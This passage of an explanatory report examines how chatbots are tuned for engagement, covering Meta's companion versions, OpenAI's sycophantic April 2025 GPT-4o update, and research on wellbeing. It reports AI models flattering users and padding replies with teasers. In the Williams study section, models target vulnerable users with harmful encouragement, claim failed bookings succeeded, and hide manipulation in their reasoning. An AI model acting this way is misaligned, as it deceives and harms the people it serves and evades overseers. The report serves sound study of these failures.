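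Annotators saw much smaller improvements. Before the launch, they compared each version with its predecessor and preferred the new one between 50.2 and 52.5 per cent of the time. They preferred version 7 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 46.2 per cent of comparisons, up from 38.5 per cent for version 2. The report gives no such comparisons for versions 8 to 15, so we don't know whether people thought version 13's responses were better, although active users engaged 19.4 per cent more with it.

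Meta uses the A/B test to judge every update, but Nie and colleagues do not name a minimum lift that a version must reach for release. They count version 12 among the deployed models and do not say whether Meta withdrew it. By contrast, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space that the company spent three months adding voice to its app, found no change in any of its numbers, spent about a week looking for a bug, and eventually removed the feature.

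### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 looked like the best model yet on user prompts, where the reward model scored it above version 11 in 70.7 per cent of cases. On internal prompts it scored higher in only 43.7 per cent, and with real users depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards responses unlike those the reward model had learned to judge, so the high scores for those responses meant little. They also blame heavy use of emojis, but their appendix shows emojis in 16.7 per cent of version 12's responses on internal prompts, compared with 27.8 per cent for version 1.

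Meta responded by deciding that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and by treating a large gap between win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 won 68.1 per cent on user prompts and had the largest breadth lift of all. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well. The gap looks like the better warning, because it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

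This guardrail protects engagement from a faulty reward model, but it does not protect users when the reward model is accurate. A version that kept people chatting by making them feel guilty about leaving could have a win rate of 60 per cent, pass the week-long test with good gains in engagement and become the baseline for the next cycle.

### Unprompted pictures and positive replies

Two of the post-launch gains came largely from images. In version 9, users could ask a character for an image, and breadth rose by 1.7 per cent over a text-only version. In version 10, characters began sending unrequested images, and breadth rose by another 2.1 per cent. Version 10 included other improvements, but Nie and colleagues call the unrequested images its main driver of engagement.

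Meta taught the model when to send a picture by training it on examples where several reviewers agreed that the moment suited a picture and that the description sent to the image generator fitted the conversation. Fine-tuning produced this timing, although an unexpected picture looks to a user like a feature of the app. Someone inspecting the app's menus and settings could therefore easily miss it.

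The tone also changed. A language model acting as judge rated 47.3 per cent of version 1's responses as positive in sentiment and 63 per cent of version 8's, the last version with a figure in the appendix. More than half of that rise came before the public launch, when Meta was relying mainly on annotators and internal testers, so we can't attribute all of it to what users rewarded. The researchers describe the later responses as more uplifting and supportive. They may well be, especially as lecturing also declined, but a character that agrees with everything would also score well, and the report does not test whether the positive responses were honest or good for the person receiving them.

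### No measure of wellbeing

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they measure no effect on users' wellbeing. They did not ask users whether they felt better or lonelier, slept less, saw friends less often or wished they had spent the time differently. They also do not report results by age. They describe safety filters and reviews but do not report how often the characters gave harmful responses. They do track needless refusals, which fell by more than half on user prompts.

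That doesn't show that the characters harmed anyone. Users would probably welcome some of the improvements. By version 8, characters broke their creators' instructions in 5.8 per cent of responses, down from 26.6 per cent in version 2, and Meta largely stopped them replying in English to people who wrote in Hindi.

### Other companion developers

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, published the closest equivalent, *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. It says that until mid-2024 the company judged models by A/B tests of user retention, time spent in the app and number of conversation turns. The tests lasted a week or more, and users' attachment to characters confounded the results. When MiniMax swapped the model behind a familiar character, some users complained on social media or switched back, even if the new model was better by the company's standards.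 Meta's one-week tests could have the same problem, which would make a new version look worse than it is.

MiniMax now relies more on simulated 100-turn conversations, in which models play both the user and the character and another model looks for faults. Most are storytelling faults, such as confusing two characters or repeating a plot, but one, called "AI Silence", is a reply from the character without a "hook" that invites the user to write back. A test like this can favour engagement before any user has used the model.

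To collect training data, MiniMax has a large team of annotators use the live product as stand-ins for ordinary users. It records their likes, regenerated responses, session lengths and numbers of turns. It reports that session length predicts satisfaction well and the number of turns less well, but publishes no figures. It also warns that models trained on the raw signals drift towards controversial or "clickbait" content, much as Pang and colleagues found with BlenderBot. To prevent this, it corrects for annotators' habits and discards signals attached to poor writing. It then applies reinforcement learning, stopping when the responses begin to lose variety, often by the second pass through the data. The retrained model goes back into the product for the next round. The company says it aims to "continuously deepen emotional bonds".

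Chai has kept publishing too, in less detail. Its later work relies on blending, which Beauchamp described to Latent Space as sending half of all requests to a clever model and half to a funny one, at random. Chai Research credits the technique with a 30 per cent improvement in retention. To compare blends over time, *Blending Is All You Need* fits a curve to the share of a group of users who are active at time *t*:

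engagement = α × *t*^γ

The first number, α, sets the starting level of engagement. The second, γ, sets how fast engagement falls, and is negative when interest fades. If γ is −0.5, engagement on day 4 is half what it was on day 1. Unlike Meta's week-long averages, the two numbers show whether a chatbot does better because it makes a stronger first impression or because it keeps people for longer.

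Beauchamp said in the same interview that Chai once tested about three models a week and now tests 20 to 50 a day, many of them from outside developers, by showing users pairs of responses and asking which is better. About 5,000 responses are enough to rank a model. In 2023 Chai was only planning to use reinforcement learning. It now reports continuous gains from using it on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and advertises a talk on how its development cycle optimises for retention. Chai Research's *Applied Research* names engagement and monetisation as the metrics that improve when the company's AI improves.

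Character.AI has disclosed much less. In August 2024 it announced that it would use more models from other companies and put more resources into post-training, the stages after pre-training (quoted in Willison, 2024). Second-hand summaries of its blog add some detail. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) reports that the company had tuned open models for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence, and that engagement had risen. Blockchain.News describes reinforcement learning "based on user feedback" as part of the safety process for the company's Kaiju models, but this feedback could be anything from abuse reports to hearts.

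## Recognising when the tuning has gone wrong

When training for engagement goes wrong, the chatbot usually overdoes something that people like in small amounts. Encouragement can become sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Follow-up questions can become so habitual that every answer ends with one. A companion character's affection can become pleading when the user tries to leave, which researchers have tested for by saying goodbye to companion apps. Which behaviour the chatbot overdoes depends on the signal used in training, as Meta found when training on heart reactions made its chatbot say "bye" too often.

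One example of any of these proves little, because some ideas deserve praise and some answers need a follow-up. Bad tuning shows up as a pattern, such as praise that stays the same when the idea gets worse. The pattern is harder to find if the chatbot behaves this way only with people who respond well to it, since most users and testers will never see the behaviour. Usage figures don't help much, because they may well improve, as they did in April 2025 when OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

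### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

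On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like XiaoIce's long-run averages, this measure would catch flattery that people tire of but miss flattery they keep enjoying.

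OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards, as in Meta's experiment with hearts. The April update combined changes to memory, user feedback and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight the thumbs data had.

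Adding a second reward can weaken the influence of the original one, even if nobody changes the original. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can either answer candidly or flatter them. Training scores the answer using the primary reward signal and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two weights add up to 1, so any weight given to the ratings reduces the weight of the primary signal.

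| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with thumbs weighted 0.2 | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| Total with thumbs weighted 0.4 | 0.68 | **0.72** |

The primary signal always scores the candid reply higher, but once the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third, training favours the flattering reply. The model's behaviour need not look alarming just before that point, which may partly explain why changes that seemed harmless individually had such a large combined effect.

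The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the version used before the rollback. According to Fortune (2025), it included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI did not mention such a line in its account of the causes, but its quickest remedy was to change the prompt, so training probably wasn't the only influence on how bad the flattery looked.

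### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered an ordinary user into a bad decision could pass them.

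The account also says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Employees gave The New York Times a more detailed account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH performed best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper gives the size of the difference.

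HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

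In both accounts, good test results outweighed the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ on how clear those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees said a team had identified the problem and was discussing it by name. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Both accounts also indicate that people who talked to HH noticed something that the company's metrics did not show.

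OpenAI promised to block future releases over behavioural problems, including on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries say were already in development. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had used user signals to train GPT-4o before it introduced the thumbs reward. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. The longer text of their article, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question, and OpenAI trained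 the model on which one they preferred. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

Letting users choose between two answers avoids one weakness of hearts and thumbs, because the user sees an alternative. But the choice still records only which answer they prefer on reading. A person asking whether to confront their boss may choose the answer that takes their side, and OpenAI can't tell from that click how the confrontation went.

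OpenAI's explanation of 2 May covers the new thumbs reward and says that the company measures side-by-side preferences in A/B tests. It does not mention LUPO, the head-to-head training that, according to the Journal's sources, first made GPT-4o popular.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals had barely improved on tests of science and reasoning. Yet those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. That combination should have been a warning. People may prefer a model that is no more capable because it explains things more clearly or because it flatters them, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

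Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the signals were working. In the text that Low reprinted, one person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "like a 'wow' bump". The article gives no figures, and other changes to ChatGPT could have attracted users at the same time.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was controversial when OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but they also increased with HH.

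Even earlier, in 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology, employees argued over whether companion chatbots would manipulate people emotionally. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Others argued at the time that adults should be free to use such products. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

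### Growth targets after the rollback

The rollback removed the worst of ChatGPT's flattery but not all of it. It restored GG, a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too "sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. A model's abilities and manner are part of the same system, so restoring an older version to remove a fault can also remove unrelated improvements.

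The Journal reported that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and assigned more people and resources to the problem. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October Turley sent staff another "Code Orange", this time about growth. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told The New York Times that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI was now treating a fall in the chatbot's warmth as a commercial problem, within months of treating too much warmth as a safety problem. The target does not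 show that the company went back to training for attachment, because a faster app or better search could also meet it.

Altman was more specific in December, when he declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo reported by Schechner and colleagues, he called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. They wrote that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now enjoy the benefits. OpenAI said that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. These are reasonable precautions, but outsiders cannot check whether they work without the weights or the test results.

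OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason, reported in To Vima. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Usage was low partly because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to subscribers, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

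More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement or related decisions. One user credited the model with saving his life, while other users and their families blamed it for serious harm. Users had rejected the HH version within two days, but some grew deeply attached to other versions. Public complaints are therefore a good way to find flattery that annoys people, but not flattery that they value.

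### Follow-up suggestions and teaser endings

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* points out that ChatGPT often ended its answer to a single request with several suggestions for what to do next. The article attributes this to pressure to increase engagement, summarising reporting by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, that OpenAI wanted weekly users to become daily ones, and that some employees objected. This is plausible, but the habit could also come from annotators who like helpful offers, or from a line in the system prompt.

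In early 2026 ChatGPT's endings became more like advertising, hinting at something it had not yet told the user instead of offering a next step. OpenAI acknowledged this in March, when it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's examples, including "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The reporter, who had previously published custom instructions for turning the endings off, noticed an improvement soon after the update.

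A teaser is better evidence than a follow-up question that a chatbot is prolonging the conversation. A question such as "Which city are you flying from?" may lead to a better answer, but a chatbot that promises three more things could usually have listed them already. The user has to send another message to get them, which makes the conversation longer without making it more useful. OpenAI's note does not say whether user signals had encouraged the teasers. They could also have come from the web pages that language models learn from, where teasers are common.

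Complaints about flattery also continued. By September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users considered the flattery as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person can't settle the matter, and a much larger number might not either if the chatbot treats users differently.

### Training on simulated users

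Williams and colleagues studied that possibility with simulated users, because testing it on real people would have been expensive and potentially harmful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and hopes for approval.
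- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight or another reservation, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the error.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, a user asks about a divisive subject in a way that gives away their own opinion.

These contained 28 narrower scenarios, with about 128,000 different openings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply. The researchers collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the chatbot to produce more of the first kind and fewer of the second, and repeated the process with the new version. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without pairs of answers to the same question.

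At first, every simulated user gave feedback the researchers call gameable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win the user's approval. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy-talk and agreeing with extreme political views. In booking-assistance it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and in action-advice it left out the drawbacks of risky choices. The researchers admit that the action-advice set-up was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly.

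### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Most people presumably do not want a chatbot to encourage their worst impulses, so Williams and colleagues ran therapy-talk again with a mixed population in which only 2 per cent of users gave gameable feedback. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained model gave appropriate advice to the independent users and harmful encouragement to the vulnerable ones. It did so even in a version where the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

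Suppose that 98 users in every 100 give a thumbs-up only for sound advice and the other two give one only for encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, while one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it rewards and get all 100. Training reinforces whatever each group rewards, so this can happen without anyone intending it. A developer looking at the average would see approval rise from 98 to 100 per cent and might reasonably conclude that the chatbot had improved.

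Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, even when all users gave gameable feedback. When only 2 per cent did, there was no difference in scores. The benchmarks did not include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check. A model trained on a population with 10 per cent vulnerable users wrote private notes before it answered. In these notes, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the facts. It rarely stated a harmful motive openly. An inspector who looked only for admissions of manipulation would have missed most of the manipulation.

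### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when those examples made up to 75 per cent of the data. The developer would have had a model that looked safer but still harmfully encouraged vulnerable users.

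The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a longer set of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised most of the bad replies, but the borderline ones it let through still taught the model being trained to behave badly.

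In booking assistance, filtering changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, and a real customer might too. Someone who has decided not to travel has no reason to complain, unlike a customer who reaches the airport and finds that the booking was never made.

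### What simulated users can show

The experiments show that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users, provided that the group rewards harmful replies and the conversation contains some clue to who belongs to it. Because the researchers invented these users and wrote the rules for their feedback, the experiments cannot show how many real people would reward such replies or how easily a model could recognise them. Commercial chatbots are also trained on several rewards at once. A strong reward for honesty or safety might prevent the behaviour, but it might not, since the safety examples had so little effect.

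Real products can supply the necessary clues, since a chatbot's memory may include signs that a user is lonely, has recently lost a job or tends to follow its advice. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The GPT-4o update supports part of the simulation's result, because user feedback probably made a real chatbot more flattering. It provides little evidence about targeting, because HH flattered people so indiscriminately that users posted its replies as jokes.

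Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased. An early trial with a different training method gave similar results, so neither the Llama model nor the algorithm seems to explain the behaviour. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found in a study with human participants that training on people's judgements can teach a model to convince them that wrong answers are right. That study supports the finding of deception in general, but not the targeting of a vulnerable minority. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

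### Signs to look for

The signs below are reasons to investigate further, since each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Visible signs | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | Praise stays just as strong when the idea gets worse; the chatbot's opinion changes with the user's | The idea is good, or the user asked for encouragement |
| Prolonging | Finished answers end in a teaser; the chatbot holds back details that would have fitted in the reply | The request was unclear, or a next step would help |
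| Clinging at goodbye | Guilt, pleading or a new hook after the user has said they are leaving | The user set up a role-play in which the character would react this way |
| Selective behaviour | A user who seems independent gets sound advice, while one who seems dependent gets encouragement for the same harmful plan | The chatbot is adapting its wording to the user without changing the advice |

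## Judging the harm

A chatbot can flatter people, tease them with unfinished answers and plead with them to stay, and still not leave them measurably worse off. Whether its tuning is excessive therefore depends on the standard a reviewer uses: how much time people spend with the chatbot, whether they approve of that time on reflection, or whether their wellbeing falls.

### Three standards of excess

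Time and frequency of use are the easiest things to measure, because companies already record them, but they are a poor guide to harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which intense use at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing. Heavy users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well, but those with few friends and relatives to talk to scored badly, especially if they had come for companionship. A limit on hours would treat both groups alike, and it would not prevent a chatbot from giving someone terrible advice in a short conversation.

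A user's considered judgement is a better guide to what they value than what they want in the moment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A chatbot that always supplies the next message may be doing much the same. Applying this standard means asking users what they think of their use, and their answers are only as reliable as their judgement. For example, a man whom a chatbot has persuaded that he is a mathematical genius will probably approve of the time he spent with it.

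Measuring wellbeing avoids that problem but requires a comparison. Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is stricter, since a companion that pleads with users could leave them better off than having no companion, but worse off than the same companion without the pleading. Wellbeing also changes slowly, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Measuring only the user's wellbeing also leaves out harm to others, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

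The standards work best when applied in sequence. Usage records can identify people worth asking about their use, but only their answers and their wellbeing can show whether that use is excessive.

### How longer sessions can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built an economic model of people who do things they would rather not do. They compare such a person to a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that the host won't refill the bowl. Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective side, which weighs up the whole visit. The model was meant for feeds of posts and videos, but it also works if each item is a chatbot's reply. It has four quantities:

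- *v* is the average value of a reply to the reflective side, while that side is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each reply, that the reflective side still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that a reply triggers the impulse to continue, whether or not the reflective side wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

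A visit has a wanted part, which lasts until the reflective side has had enough, and an unwanted part, which lasts until the impulse fades. Adding the two gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so each wanted reply brings a net benefit of 1 and each unwanted reply causes a loss of 1.

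| Version of the chatbot | *q* | *p* | Expected replies | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two versions both double the length of the session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other wipes it out.

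If *p* rises above 5/6, the reflective side expects to lose by visiting and stops opening the app. A company that can change only *p* therefore gets the most engagement at 5/6, where its users gain nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general for such a company, even if it sells no advertising and wrongly believes that longer sessions mean happier users.

Real changes to a chatbot rarely raise *p* alone. A warmer reply, for example, may be both more valuable and harder to leave. If *v* in the example rises along with *p* (*v* = 2 + *p*), the user's benefit increases at first and peaks at about 6.5, when sessions last about six replies. Engagement keeps growing until sessions reach 14 or 15 replies and the benefit has fallen to zero. In this case, some tuning for engagement is good for users, and the harm comes from continuing past the peak.

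In the model, retention is a better sign that users benefit than session length is, because users stop returning once visits do them more harm than good. But the model assumes that users can predict how a visit will go and that the replies do not change what they want. Both assumptions may be false for someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and that person may keep returning even though the visits do them more harm than good.

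### Emotional dependence

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested whether a friendlier chatbot changes what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs. Increasing the vector's strength made the model joke, describe feelings and express interest in the user, while decreasing it made the model cold and formal.

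Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five chatbot versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the friendly versions reported feeling sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists describe this pattern, which is also found in addiction, as wanting something more while liking it less.

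About 23 per cent of participants showed that pattern individually. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones produced one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional subjects. These cases are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and a little regret at the end of a month-long routine is little cause for alarm.

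The friendly versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. But after a month, people assigned to emotional conversations had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with a rough baseline, a separate group who had chatted only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. The emotional conversations therefore seem more likely to have failed to help than to have done harm.

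Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting, halfway between neutral and the maximum, because full-strength friendliness put people off. A company that picked the most engaging version could therefore unintentionally end up with the one that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate setting.

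The best-known trial gives less support to the worry about engaging design. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence. But people chose how long to chat, so a bad month could explain both the extra chatting and the loneliness.

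The trial's random assignments can show cause and effect. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, and that it did not lead to worse outcomes. For the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those with text. That comparison is too favourable to the voice, however, because it leaves out any harm the voice does by lengthening use. The average participant barely exceeded the required five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

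OpenAI looked for those people among its own users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Of those surveyed, 1,743 were heavy users, meaning they had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Heavy users' conversations contained more emotional content, but most of it came from a small group. Only a minority of heavy users, and of ordinary users, considered ChatGPT a friend. People volunteered for the survey through a pop-up, so those who felt strongly either way may be over-represented.

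The evidence does not support calling any of this addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review acknowledged that bonds with chatbots and robots can be meaningful, but found no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Loneliness and lost human contact

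Heavy users may be lonelier because lonely people use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found evidence that people who felt less connected went on to turn to chatbots more, and that people who turned to chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. The second result appeared on a single question about emotional isolation but not on a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn urge caution about both results.

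If chatbots make people lonelier, it may be because they take up time people would have spent with others. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively, confided in them more or relied on them more for company spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. Spending less time with people accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The effects were small, though, and almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out. The second survey also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

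Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by similar people who did not use it. The Replika users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Although the researchers matched people on their earlier posts, something that happened just before users downloaded the app could still explain the difference. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they had started using them during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a break-up.

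Taking the chatbot away is a cleaner test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who took the longer break met more people in person and were slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, but the result is the best evidence so far that chatbots displace human contact.

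About 84 per cent of the study's participants used AI mostly for productivity, and during the break they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. A curt assistant that never asked a follow-up question could replace a colleague's help just as well, so the study is not evidence against companion chatbots or engagement tuning in particular.

### Relief from loneliness

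Companions helped people in some experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each conversation, and they underestimated how much the companion would help.

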